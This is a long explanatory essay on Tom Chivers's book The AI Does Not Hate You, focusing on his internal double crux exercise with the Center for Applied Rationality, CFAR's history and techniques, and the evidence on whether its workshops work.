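# Tom Chivers's account of the Center for Applied Rationality in The AI Does Not Hate You

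## The book, the organisation and what Chivers saw of it

*The AI Does Not Hate You* is a 2019 book by the British science journalist Tom Chivers about the rationalists, a community that formed around the website LessWrong and related blogs. Rationalists care about clear reasoning, and many of them worry about AI risk, here meaning the possibility that AI much more capable than people causes a global catastrophe. In the short, personal second-to-last chapter, "The internal double crux", Chivers works through his own fear about AI using a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making.

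A crux is a belief you could not change without also changing your mind about the question in dispute. In a double crux, two people who disagree look for a crux they share. In an internal double crux, one person applies the same method to two of their own conflicting beliefs or feelings.

Chivers appears to have done one guided exercise in conversation with the head of CFAR, although some people describe the chapter as a visit to a CFAR workshop.

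### How Chivers came to the rationalists

Chivers, a philosophy graduate, spent seven years at the *Telegraph* and three at BuzzFeed before going freelance in 2018. He described how the book came about in *Are you a wamb or a nerd?*, a 2022 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. It began in 2014 (on air he guessed 2013), when he reviewed *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the *Telegraph*. He took from Bostrom the point that a machine might do precisely what its makers told it to do, which could be very different from what they wanted. Chivers said that plenty of other reviewers missed this and made jokes about Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. Paul Crowley, a rationalist who worked at Google, emailed Chivers to tell him he had understood the point.

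Crowley also suggested some reading, and Chivers was soon hooked. He read Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and then the Sequences, a very long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk researcher whose writing gave LessWrong its start. Yudkowsky set out to explain why AI was dangerous, found that he first had to explain what intelligence was, and kept going. Chivers compared this to tugging at a loose thread until the whole jumper comes apart.

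In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Chivers wrote about the match for BuzzFeed, and much of his article discussed the idea that it marked real progress towards general AI. A literary agent had been taking him to lunch for some time and telling him to write a book, without much idea of the subject. After the AlphaGo article the agent proposed the rationalists. Chivers agreed because, he told Clearer Thinking, he had already downloaded "quite a lot of information about them into my brain". When BuzzFeed's British office made cuts in late 2017, Chivers took voluntary redundancy because he had a book to write, as he explained on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021.

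Chivers had been reading rationalists for years before he interviewed any for the book. For the interviews, he flew to California, stayed in what he remembered as a grim Airbnb above a nightclub in Berkeley, and tried to get people to talk to him.

### The book and its titles

The contents list at Barnes & Noble shows 42 short chapters in nine parts. Two introductory chapters precede the longest part, fifteen chapters on the case for AI risk, which cover the history of the field and the arguments for why a very capable machine might pursue a destructive goal. Chivers then turns to how rationalists think people ought to reason and how people go wrong, with chapters on probability and utilitarian arithmetic, seven on cognitive biases, and four on better habits of thought. Next he follows the community through the decline of LessWrong and the move into shared houses and meetups. A part titled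 "Dark Sides" covers the accusation that the rationalists are a cult and their quarrels over feminism and the far right. Two chapters on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, come before the closing part, "The Base Rate of the Apocalypse".

The book's last part has three chapters. In chapter 40 Chivers asks what rationalists are doing to prevent a catastrophe. Chapter 41, "The internal double crux", runs from page 260 to page 267, and chapter 42 closes the book. Chivers has therefore spent some 250 pages on other people's arguments before he does the exercise and turns to his own reaction to them.

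The title comes from Yudkowsky's line "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", which goes on to say that you are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. The paperback was renamed *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*. Chivers explained that a new editor thought the book was more about the community than about AI, and he suspected that disappointing sales also played a part. Crowley added under that answer that loads of people had taken the first title to mean that AI was good. Goodreads also lists a paperback called *The Rationalists* (2019). All three titles refer to the same book, and the chapter on the internal double crux is not a later addition, since reviewers were already discussing it in 2019.

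Chivers likes his subjects, and readers have disagreed about whether this helps. One Goodreads reviewer called the book "half science reporting, half fan letter". Scott Aaronson's *Book Review* of October 2019 praised it as nearly the only outsider's study of the rationalists that tries to judge their ideas as true or false, rather than as quirky or offensive. Aaronson, a computer scientist, is hardly neutral either, since he has friends in the community and Chivers takes his side in one of the book's episodes. Chivers's sympathy matters to the CFAR chapter because he came to the exercise willing to try it, which a more hostile reporter might not have been.

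### What CFAR is

CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that works on AI risk. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had found that people struggled to think clearly about the subject and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to find out what could be done about that. The first attempts, according to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, were an eight-day "minicamp" that began in May 2011 and a longer boot camp that summer. The organisation's legal papers date from July 2011 and carry the name Feynman Foundation. The present name appeared in May 2012, and 2012 is the year usually given for the founding. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists the founders as Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch.

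CFAR's staff give AI a smaller part in their account of its origins. In CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops*, they write that some of the founders were "extreme fans" of the Sequences and of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. These founders wanted to see whether techniques for forming true beliefs and achieving one's goals would work on people in person. The two accounts are broadly compatible. The people who built a general training in reasoning found it attractive in itself, and MIRI also had a reason to want more people who could reason about AI.

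The second motive had become explicit by the time Chivers was working on the book. In December 2016 Salamon announced that CFAR would focus on AI safety, and around the end of that year she replaced Galef as president. From February 2018 CFAR also ran workshops with MIRI for computer scientists, eight of them in the first year, which mixed rationality training with material on AI risk. Chivers was therefore taking his fear of AI to people who were already convinced the danger was real. His guide was not neutral on that question, though this doesn't make the exercise a sales pitch.

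### What happened at a workshop

CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, was residential, lasted four and a half days and was open to applicants from the public. CFAR says it ran about sixty of them over roughly a decade. Rice and Naik count eight in 2017 and quote CFAR's figures from about that time: most workshops had around 32 participants, some had up to 60, and 909 people had attended one by July 2017. Most took place in or near the San Francisco Bay Area. CFAR announced in February 2018 that it had acquired a permanent venue, where it planned to hold workshops from that summer.

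*New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, an announcement from CFAR's early years, lists a price of $3,900 for a three-day workshop, with six hours of classes a day in groups of four to six. Today CFAR charges between $1,900 and $4,900 depending on income, including food and a bed. A full-price place in the late 2010s probably cost about $4,000.

CFAR stopped holding workshops in 2020 and brought back a revised version in 2025, so its current descriptions are close to the late-2010s course but don't match it exactly. CFAR tells applicants that the new workshop isn't identical to the classic one but "has most of the best bits". Breakfast starts at 8 a.m. and scheduled activities run until 9 or 9:30 p.m. Participants generally share bedrooms and eat together, and staff split them into smaller groups for most of the day. The staff advise some people to stay away, including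 anyone uncomfortable with a lot of socialising and anyone with high anxiety or pressing stress, who might find the experience "overwhelming or destabilizing". They worry about this because much of the work is on participants' own current problems.

CFAR's *sample schedule* lists more than twenty sessions. On the first evening, participants write a list of "bugs", things in their lives that they would like to fix, and they use the list in later classes. One class teaches trigger-action planning, which means tying a small action to a definite cue so that it becomes automatic. Another teaches Focusing, the philosopher Eugene Gendlin's method for putting a vague feeling into words. Participants also learn to look for their cruxes, and one evening they can test their social fears by, for example, singing in public. In an optional session on the third night, a small circle helps each member with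 the most important problem in that person's life.

### How much of this Chivers saw

Chivers seems to have seen very little of the Center for Applied Rationality, judging by the reviews and the passages that readers have copied out of the chapter. Nothing in them indicates that he attended a workshop.

The clearest evidence of whom Chivers spoke to is a *Times Literary Supplement* review, quoted by the book's publisher, Hachette, which describes him telling "the head of CFAR" that he is scared for his children. The quotation doesn't name this person, and the title could mean either CFAR's president or its executive director. Salamon was president throughout the period. Pete Michaud was executive director until February 2018, and Timothy Telleen-Lawton followed him. Salamon is much the most likely of the three. In an interview after the book came out, Chivers named her as one of two rationalists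 whose disagreement would make him suspect that he was wrong. He also praised her as "very good at guiding you through the thought processes of rationalism", which sounds as if he was remembering the exercise. Where they talked is less clear. His trip to Berkeley is the obvious occasion, but he did some of his research remotely. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky would answer only technical questions, and by Skype.

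Peter McCluskey, who has been mostly an insider in the community since 2012, is the best source on how much of CFAR's teaching Chivers covered. In *Book review* (2019), he called the chapter "a really great description of maybe 3% of what CFAR teaches", and compared Chivers to a blind man who describes the upper half of an elephant's trunk very clearly. He identified the 3% as the internal double crux and mentioned no other CFAR class. His figure is close to the literal share, since one class out of more than twenty is less than five percent of the timetable, even without counting the evenings, shared meals and follow-up calls.

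Other readers noticed that Chivers had spent little time with rationalists in person. Dan Elton, a regular at LessWrong meetups who reviewed the book on Goodreads, thought Chivers had at most met a few people in the Bay Area and gone to one meetup in Britain. Elton liked the book but wished Chivers had gone to some parties. Chivers describes his research similarly. He told Clearer Thinking that he had tried to get interviews in Berkeley and "a few people were kind enough" to agree. Elsewhere he has said that he "didn't get an all-access pass to the rationalist community" and was more on its fringe.

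Part of the reason was that rationalists were nervous of him. When Chivers introduced himself on a forum for readers of Slate Star Codex, one person warned the others that he was planning a hatchet job. Alexander replied by offering to bet $1,000, payable to charity, that the book would be fair, and he later won. In the book, Chivers also describes a senior rationalist in California who refused to go on the record, partly out of worry that too much public attention would turn AI risk into an angry political argument. People that wary might well have hesitated to let a reporter sit in on a workshop where strangers talk about the worst problems in their lives.

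This doesn't prove that Chivers never attended a workshop. But it would be odd for a journalist to spend four and a half days in a shared house with thirty rationalists and write up only one conversation. It would be odder still for McCluskey, who complained about how little of CFAR was in the book, to overlook his attendance.

CFAR also appears elsewhere in the book. David Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, wrote that it features in "various episodes Chivers recounts", and that reading them made him want to find out more about its courses. He didn't list the episodes, and no chapter title mentions CFAR. The most likely places are chapter 33, on the community's life offline, and chapter 40, on what rationalists are doing about AI. The chapters on biases are less likely, though a reader might expect them to cover an organisation that trains people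 to reason better. McCluskey complained that Chivers never seemed to connect the exercise with overcoming biases, although many rationalists see CFAR as a continuation of that project.

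## The internal double crux exercise and what Chivers made of it

The exercise Chivers did is a one-person version of a method for two people, and the two-person version is easier to follow. Suppose you think schools should have dress codes. A friend asks why, and you answer that dress codes reduce distraction and make differences in family income less visible. If the friend could show you that they do neither, you might well change your mind, or discover that you had another reason. Your beliefs about distraction and income are your cruxes. The example comes from Duncan Sabien's *Participant Handbook* (2021), which grew out of CFAR's workshop worksheets.

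Now suppose the friend opposes dress codes. In a double crux, you look for a second statement that you also disagree about, and that could change either person's mind about the first. Perhaps your friend thinks clothes make no difference to how well pupils concentrate, but would accept a dress code if they did. Whether dress codes help pupils concentrate is then a crux for both of you, and somebody could research it. Sabien considers the exercise a success once both people accept the same if-then statements about dress codes, even if they still disagree about whether to have them.

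### The one-person version

Sabien's main example of an internal conflict is a person who wants to get good at running but never wants to get off the couch. He suggests thinking of this person as a collection of "sub-agents", each concerned with some of the person's goals and informed about different things. The part that wants to run keeps track of health and long-term plans, while the part that wants to stay in and watch Netflix keeps track of tiredness and comfort. On this theory both parts have tunnel vision, but neither is stupid or lazy. If you call one of them "good" and use willpower to overrule the other, you lose the information the other had, and you probably don't enjoy the run.

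The handbook sets out four steps:

1. Find a conflict. It might be a nagging "should" that goes against what you are doing, or a thought you feel you aren't supposed to have.
2. Choose two sides and name them charitably, as they feel from the inside. Sabien prefers "I deserve rest" to "I'm lazy".
3. Begin with the side that feels more urgent or is easier to dismiss. Explain why its reaction seems right, what the other side doesn't understand, and what would go wrong if the other side made all the decisions. Then see whether any of this rings true from the opposite point of view, and ask the same questions there.
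4. Go back and forth until each side has absorbed the other's reasons. Put the result as an if-then statement and check for any hesitation you haven't voiced.

Sabien adds that the sub-agents are a metaphor, and that people who dislike it can imagine holding each view in turn. He warns people to keep checking how things feel, because it is easy to produce a neat verbal story that leaves the conflict unresolved. If a subject feels unsafe even to think about, he recommends settling that first, with one side arguing that the subject is safe to consider and the other that it isn't. For harder cases, he suggests asking a friend or adviser for help. The process can end with a change of plan or with the discomfort going away.

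The theory behind the exercise is weaker than the procedure. Sabien argues that when one person has contradictory beliefs or desires, at least one of the underlying models of the world must be wrong or incomplete. That is reasonable for beliefs, but someone who knew everything about running and lying on the couch could still want to do both. CFAR graded the technique "preliminary/tentative", the lowest of the handbook's five levels of confidence, and described some of its sources as "useful-even-if-wrong". One of these is Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy that treats the mind as a set of well-meaning parts. CFAR was still revising the technique in 2021, so the version Chivers encountered before his book came out in 2019 may have differed in its details.

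### Chivers's two sides

One side of Chivers accepted the case for AI risk, or at least could no longer dismiss it, but the other side recoiled from it with what he called an instinctive "yuck".

Chivers had a reason to take the subject personally. In *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, an article he wrote for The Irish Times when the book came out, he recalled someone telling him: "I don't expect your children to die of old age." Rationalists who say this mean that AI will either kill his children or make them immortal. In his *Book review*, Scott Aaronson identified whether Chivers should worry about his two children as one of the questions running through the whole book. Chivers replied that Aaronson had clearly understood what he was trying to do.

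In the exercise, Chivers compared AI with climate change. He could picture his children's lives in a hotter world. Coastlines would have moved, storms would be more of a danger, and there would be famines "in parts of the world I don't go", but he could imagine his children having jobs and living much as he does, with most of the suffering out of sight. He couldn't picture their lives after an intelligence explosion, in which an AI that is good at designing AIs keeps improving itself until it is far cleverer than people. He thought guessing what such a machine would do was pointless, just as it would be stupid for a gorilla to wonder how humanity was going to change the world.

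This comparison led him to the source of the "yuck". "I feel that parents should be able to advise their children," he told his guide. If general AI arrived in their lifetime, he couldn't tell them how best to live, because he didn't know what their lives would look like or even whether he would recognise them as human lives. He said, "I'm scared for my children," then realised he was crying and apologised.

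The climate comparison is the cleverest part of this. Both dangers threaten Chivers's children, and he doesn't play down climate change. If the "yuck" were just a dislike of bad news about the future, the thought of famine should have produced it too. Since it was so much stronger for AI, he could look for what was different about AI, and he found that he had no picture of his children's future at all. That would be true even if AI went well, because a parent has no more useful advice for a child who will live forever than for one whom a machine is about to kill.

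Chivers's account matches the first half of CFAR's procedure well. He found a conflict and let the side that was easier to dismiss explain itself. A double crux is harder to see. "Parents should be able to advise their children" may be a crux for the recoil, which might fade if he thought he could still advise them. It isn't a crux for the argument that AI is dangerous, because that argument doesn't depend on what parents can tell their children. His exercise looks closer to Focusing, the method of putting a vague feeling into words, which Sabien recommends as an aid when an internal double crux gets difficult.

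### His own verdict

Before he describes the exercise, Chivers warns readers that it sounds "a bit mystical and self-helpy", and then adds, "It's not." Peter McCluskey, who quotes the warning in his *Book review*, thought it apt. Nothing in the exercise is mystical, since it amounts to a structured conversation about why something upsets you. "Self-helpy" is harder to deny, because CFAR borrowed some of the ideas from psychotherapy and wanted the technique to help people with their motivation.

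Chivers later praised Anna Salamon as a guide in warmer terms than any he is known to have used about the technique. If she led him through the exercise, it's hard to tell how much of the effect came from internal double crux and how much from talking to a perceptive person who took his worry seriously.

Reviewers mostly found the scene moving. The *Times Literary Supplement*, in the extract that Hachette UK reproduces, called it "a resonant moment", and David Wood was probably thinking of it when he mentioned touching stories towards the end of the book. On Goodreads, even Tom H., who cited his dislike of the rationalist movement as a reason to consider a one-star rating, enjoyed the last couple of chapters more than the rest. He would have liked a whole book about what it feels like to force yourself to accept uncomfortable truths. These reactions are good evidence that Chivers can write,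 but little evidence of what the exercise did for him.

### A feeling, a belief, or a more accurate belief

An exercise like this could show a person where a feeling comes from, change their beliefs, or make their beliefs more accurate. People who recommend such techniques can easily go from claiming that the techniques reveal the source of a feeling to claiming that they make beliefs more accurate.

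Chivers makes a good case that he found the source of a feeling. He began with a vague "yuck" and ended with a specific fear, which he could explain and which seems to have surprised him. He could still be wrong, because people are often wrong about why they feel as they do, and a father who says aloud that he is scared for his children may well cry whatever method led him to say it. But the contrast with climate change gives his explanation some support beyond the tears.

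It is less clear whether the exercise changed a belief, because the passages readers have quoted contain no estimate of AI risk from before the conversation to compare with one from after it. It could have helped him indirectly. Elsewhere in the handbook, Sabien describes "question substitution", in which people unknowingly answer an easier question than the one they face. Someone wondering whether a plan will succeed may really be asking how unpleasant it is to imagine the plan failing. Chivers might have been doing something similar, letting "I hate thinking about this" stand in for "this probably won't happen". Once he knew that the "yuck" was about advising his children, he had no reason to count it as evidence against AI risk. On this reading, the exercise helped him with a bias, which is the connection McCluskey thought Chivers had missed. But Chivers doesn't seem to have described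 it this way.

There is no sign that the exercise made Chivers's beliefs about AI more accurate, and it's hard to see how it could have done so directly, since he learned something about himself but nothing new about AI. It might even have made his beliefs less accurate. Earlier in the book, Chivers explains the availability bias, which is the habit of judging things to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. A fear that had just made him cry would have come to mind very easily.

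Chapter 35 of Chivers's book is titled "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth", according to the contents list at Barnes & Noble, and that principle applies to his own reaction. Critics of the rationalists like to explain the worry about AI by the psychology of the worriers. One such explanation, as Gavin, another Goodreads reviewer, paraphrases it, is that of course people in Silicon Valley think good software will save the world. This could be true of every one of them and AI could still be dangerous. Likewise, Chivers could be entirely right about why he recoiled without learning anything about whether the danger is real. Gavin allows that amateur psychoanalysis is fine as long as you do it to yourself and don't take it too seriously.

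### From the fear to a number

After the exercise Chivers finishes the book by asking how likely a catastrophe is, and he answers mainly by deferring to surveys of AI researchers. Gavin reconstructs the result as about a 14 per cent chance of catastrophic AI. He multiplies 80 per cent, roughly for general AI arriving within a century, by 17 per cent for its turning out very badly:

0.80 × 0.17 = 0.136

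Gavin calculated the 14 per cent figure, and Chivers may not have given a single number. Gavin also describes both inputs as shares of researchers, and multiplying those would be a mistake. If 17 per cent of researchers expect a disaster, the chance of disaster isn't necessarily 17 per cent. But in his own article for The Irish Times, Chivers treats the survey results as probabilities. He wrote that the researchers' median answer gave superintelligent AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2075, and that on average they saw a 15 to 20 per cent chance of "existential catastrophe", meaning everyone dead. If they meant the chance once such an AI exists, the combined figure is between 13.5 and 18 per cent, so 14 per cent is a reasonable summary of what those surveys implied in 2019.

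The exercise in chapter 41 does not affect this arithmetic, but it may have made Chivers more willing to look at the number and treat it as a fact about his own family. It was also sensible of him to take the odds from other people straight after the exercise, when his own sense of the danger was most vivid.

Gavin disliked this deference. He thought Chivers had moved from extreme scepticism (below 1 per cent, by Gavin's reckoning) to serious worry, but was too modest to weigh the arguments for himself. Gavin didn't find the two sides equally convincing and thought Chivers should have said so. Another Goodreads reviewer, Andrii Zakharov, found the story of how Chivers came to take AI risk seriously "quite weak" and said it hadn't changed his beliefs at all.

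In the article Chivers also makes a second argument, which relies much less on the surveys. Even if the researchers are wrong by a factor of ten, he has a 1 or 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in his children's lifetime to set against a chance of about 0.5 per cent that they will die in a road accident, and he spends "an awful lot of time worrying about that". The survey figures would have to be at least 30 times too high for AI to be the smaller danger. They could be, since nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction and the factor of ten is arbitrary. But a parent who worries about roads would need some reason to think the experts were that wrong. The comparison is also in the spirit of the exercise, because it turns a question about the human species into one about his two children.

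### What he has said since

Chivers seems to have said little in public about the exercise after the book came out, though he has said more about AI risk. In a 2020 interview he said that it was debatable whether AI was a serious problem but that he found the idea plausible. He gave the example of YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which its makers had set to maximise clicks or attention and which ended up suggesting more and more radical videos.

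In the same interview he wondered whether concern about AI might be a case of "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return it tomorrow with an enormous sum inside. He is almost certainly lying, but if he names a large enough sum, an expected-value calculation favours handing over the wallet. The comparison doesn't fit Chivers's own figures of one in seven and one in a hundred, because the puzzle only arises when the probability is minute. He had a better reason for giving his money to malaria and deworming charities. He didn't think his donations would make a difference to large AI research institutes, a view that is consistent with being frightened of AI.

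By March 2021, when Chivers took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, he was thinking about how to raise AI risk with other people. He said that people stop taking you seriously if you seem too weird, and that AI risk uses up far more of your "weirdness points" than deworming does. He liked MIRI but wouldn't recommend it to someone new to effective altruism. He also thought it would be a mistake to hide the worry about AI behind a friendly front, and suggested explaining that it comes from the same kind of calculation as the case for bed nets.

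When asked what he would add to the book if he could rewrite it, Chivers could think only of a chapter on Occam's razor that he had cut. He also admitted that the few concrete forecasts he had made as a journalist "absolutely stink". That is another reason it was better for him to take his odds of catastrophe from surveys.

These remarks predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what Chivers thinks now. The 14 per cent figure, at least, no longer looks eccentric. In 2019 Gavin thought readers were lucky that a journalist had taken such a risky position. But in September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of catastrophe, and put them at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes far higher. That doesn't make 14 per cent correct, since the researchers could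 all be wrong.

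## Whether CFAR's techniques work

McCluskey thought Chivers had missed the link between the exercise and overcoming biases. That link starts from a problem Chivers raises himself. His seven chapters on cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgment, end with what he calls "the most important bias": knowing about biases can make you more biased. Someone who has learned a list of biases can find one in almost any argument, and will probably look hardest in the arguments they already dislike. Knowing about this bias won't cure it either, if knowing about biases doesn't cure them in general. In *Book review*, McCluskey suspected Chivers of glossing over this problem.

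CFAR's solution is to have people practise on their own plans and worries instead of memorising a list of errors. On this view, the exercise in chapter 41 belongs with the bias chapters, since Chivers turns from other people's reasoning to his own. McCluskey conceded that CFAR's ideas had arguably moved too far from the study of biases to count as part of it, but he thought Chivers had separated the two by accident. As an insider, McCluskey isn't a neutral judge, and he provided some of the matching money for CFAR's winter 2013 fundraiser.

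Correcting one bias at a time can also backfire. A commenter on Salamon's *Comment reply*, her later account of why CFAR achieved less than she had hoped, gave the example of two biases that roughly cancel out: people underestimate how long projects will take, and they give too little weight to distant rewards. Someone with both biases may start about the right number of projects. Correcting only their optimism about time may lead them to give up on worthwhile projects.

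### Three other techniques

In a 2018 talk to effective altruists, Sabien, then CFAR's curriculum director, described people who have made no progress on a New Year's resolution by March because they forgot about it. Trigger-action planning is meant to address this problem. A person who has resolved to take the stairs at work might use the lift doors as the cue, and rehearse seeing them and turning left. Psychologists call such plans "implementation intentions" and had studied them long before CFAR taught them.

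"Murphyjitsu", a cross between Murphy's law and ju-jitsu, is a technique for finding problems in plans that sound fine. If you have said you will be at the airport by seven, you imagine that it is half past seven and you are still in a taxi. You can probably say at once that you were late because you hadn't packed. So you pack the night before, imagine failing again, and repeat until a failure would really surprise you.

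Chivers's exercise resembled Focusing, in which you try out a description of a vague feeling and drop it if it doesn't fit. Gendlin developed the method after finding that therapy clients who did well paid more attention to such feelings. CFAR also taught it to researchers, who may sense that they are asking slightly the wrong question before they can explain why. Salamon says Focusing gained standing at CFAR partly because it sometimes helped with real research.

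All three techniques draw on things the person already partly knows. This makes them easy to try but also limits them, since a person can't learn how long the queue at security is by using Focusing.

Sabien told his audience not to take the individual techniques too seriously. He said they were "all sort of fake", like the separate kicks and punches that a martial arts teacher invents to give beginners something to drill. He said that CFAR's staff rarely sat down to use one formally, and that people who tried to collect them all tended to stop improving early on. He wanted his listeners to acquire a general habit of seeing what is real and doing what they are trying to do, and he repeatedly asked them whether they knew what they were doing and why.

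He also predicted that his talk wouldn't work. He said people leave an hour-long talk on rationality as excited as if they had just heard about push-ups, but very few of them then do any. Sabien's handbook gives a similar warning, using tennis as the example. He guesses that, most of the time, not much happens to people who read the handbook without attending a workshop.

This is a plausible account of how people learn a skill, but it makes CFAR harder to test. If trigger-action plans fail in an experiment, an instructor can reply that the general skill was the point. A fair test would therefore have to evaluate the whole workshop by what people do afterwards rather than how they feel on the last day.

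### Old ideas and new names

Some people doubted that CFAR had come up with much. One sceptic asked a grantmaker who had recommended money for CFAR which of its ideas had helped anyone. The sceptic argued that double crux is just agreeing on which premise you disagree about, and that murphyjitsu is the pre-mortem, a planning exercise that was already well known. The sceptic also asked why CFAR charged for its advice instead of publishing it all online for free.

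The grantmaker agreed about the pre-mortem, and said that CFAR did too, but that the new name had stuck with participants when the old one hadn't. The grantmaker saw CFAR as mainly a school, and its job was to turn findings from cognitive science and other fields into something people could use. Few people learn calculus from a textbook alone, and the grantmaker had often failed to get friends to read about these ideas until a workshop made them curious.

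The grantmaker defended double crux more strongly, arguing that people who are asked for the premises behind their belief that *Nature* is the most prestigious science journal may have none to offer, but can often say what would change their minds. The sceptic replied that any such answer could be rewritten as a premise. That is true but doesn't settle much, because one question can be far easier to answer than another that is logically equivalent.

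The funder's reply succeeds as a defence of CFAR's aims, since CFAR doesn't need to have invented the techniques it teaches. It also makes some of the techniques more credible, because implementation intentions come with research that a new method would lack. But that research supports a CFAR class only indirectly. Showing that a specific plan helps people to exercise doesn't show that an hour's lesson gets them to make such plans for years. Another participant in the discussion proposed paying CFAR to put its material online and then randomly assigning people to read it or to attend a workshop. The grantmaker offered to help, and expected the reading to do little. A trial like that would have answered the question about charging much better than the argument did.

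### Why testimony is not enough

By the end of 2013, CFAR's participants were giving an average of 9.3 out of 10 when asked whether they were glad they had come. This rating doesn't measure whether they reasoned any better afterwards. People may be glad they came because they enjoyed four days with interesting strangers, and those who paid $3,900 have a reason to feel that the money was well spent.

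Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the community. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question session, Ben Pace of LessWrong recalled an exchange between a colleague and Valentine Smith, one of CFAR's founders. Smith had said that a mental technique had changed his life. The colleague asked for evidence, which a third party could check, that Smith's ideas about introspection worked, and Smith seemed puzzled by the request. Pace compared the situation to a used-car market in which every seller praises the cars and buyers can't tell which are good. Someone would say "I feel so much better" whether a technique had worked or had merely excited them.

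Pace had found CFAR events valuable, but he worried that people would keep discovering things about their own minds and never put them in a form that others could examine. Adam Scholl of CFAR answered that the organisation aimed to help create scientists more than to do science. Salamon added that a good number of AI safety researchers gave CFAR some credit for how they worked. Pace was only partly satisfied. He pointed out that having to convince other people is often how you find out whether you have learned anything yourself.

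He was right about that, and the reply is incomplete. A school for scientists can be judged by its graduates, but CFAR chose people who were already keen on science and clear thinking, and some of them would have become good researchers anyway.

### What CFAR measured

CFAR did try to get better evidence than testimonials. For its earliest workshops, in 2012, it randomly admitted 15 applicants and kept 17 others as a control group. A year later, attendees scored higher than the control group on short measures of emotional stability and "general self-efficacy", the sense that you can solve the problems you meet. Income, happiness and exercise showed no visible improvement, though with 32 people the trial could have detected only a very large effect on income. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* also warns about the two positive results, because a small trial with many outcomes tends to produce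 false positives and exaggerate the effects it does find.

Keys, a CFAR researcher, then ran a larger study without a control group. People who came to workshops between February 2014 and April 2015 filled in a survey about a week beforehand and another about a year later. The first survey had 196 respondents, and 135 of them (69 per cent) also answered the second. Their average age was about 27. Keys reported each change as an effect size, *d*:

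d = (average after − average before) / standard deviation before

A *d* of 0.3 would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. These are some of the results, with positive numbers meaning improvement:

| Outcome | *d* | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding that emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
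| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| How often people pick up a useful technique | 0.34 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Solving a reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Having useful conversations about one's own faults and plans | 0.02 | No |
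| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

These results are hard to explain by luck, since Keys listed 24 outcomes and found significant improvements in 13, and chance alone would produce about one. Most of the changes are small, but small changes that last a year would be a good result for a course of about four days. It is harder to establish whether the workshop caused the changes.

Almost everything in the table is self-reported, and a workshop can teach people which answers sound best. Keys advised putting less trust in the answers about planning for obstacles and about emotions being helpful, because CFAR teaches that both are good. Those answers produced the two largest effects in the table. The effect for emotions is also the closest the survey came to what Chivers did, and it is based on a single question that CFAR wrote.

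People who got nothing from the workshop may have ignored the second survey. If everyone who failed to reply had stayed the same, the effects would shrink to 69 per cent of their reported size, so an effect of 0.45 would become 0.31. Keys thought this assumption too pessimistic. For the two most recent workshops he chased people until 88 per cent had answered, and their average improvement was no different from that of the whole sample.

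The participants might have improved without the workshop. People in their twenties do become more conscientious, but by only about 0.03 a year, compared with the 0.24 that Keys found among participants. Those who waited longer before the second survey hadn't improved more, which also counts against steady growth. But people may still sign up for workshops when they feel stuck, and feel less stuck later whatever they do. Keys asked his colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point in their lives. The five who replied leaned very slightly towards a high point, but all stressed that they were guessing.

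A control group would have dealt with most of this. Keys rejected one as too expensive, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to come and then keep them away for a year. But CFAR was moving to a six-month follow-up by the time he wrote, so it could have randomly assigned applicants to an earlier or later workshop and compared the two groups while the second was still waiting. In *Current Evidence*, an outside evaluator deciding how carefully to test a summer programme called ESPR judged the study about as rigorous as one can be without a randomised trial, but only partly sufficient, which seems right.

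The survey provides the least evidence on the subject McCluskey cared about. It tested four reasoning errors, but participants as a whole showed no significant bias on three of them to begin with, so there was nothing to reduce. The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34 per cent got it right, and afterwards 43 per cent of a different group did, a difference that could be due to chance. The result doesn't support the claim that CFAR reduces bias, but the test was too weak to rule it out. Keys said that people's "epistemics", meaning how well they form beliefs, were not a focus of the study.

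### Salamon's doubts about internal double crux

Neither study tested internal double crux by itself. The most direct evidence about it comes from Salamon, who developed it and came to distrust some of its effects.

Salamon modelled internal double crux partly on how mathematicians read a textbook. They check that a proof is sound, notice that the theorem still doesn't feel true, and argue with themselves until they can see why it must be. She then led many people through a 90-minute exercise called "internal double crux on AI risk", in which they discussed with themselves whether the danger was real. If Salamon was Chivers's guide, he very probably did some version of this exercise.

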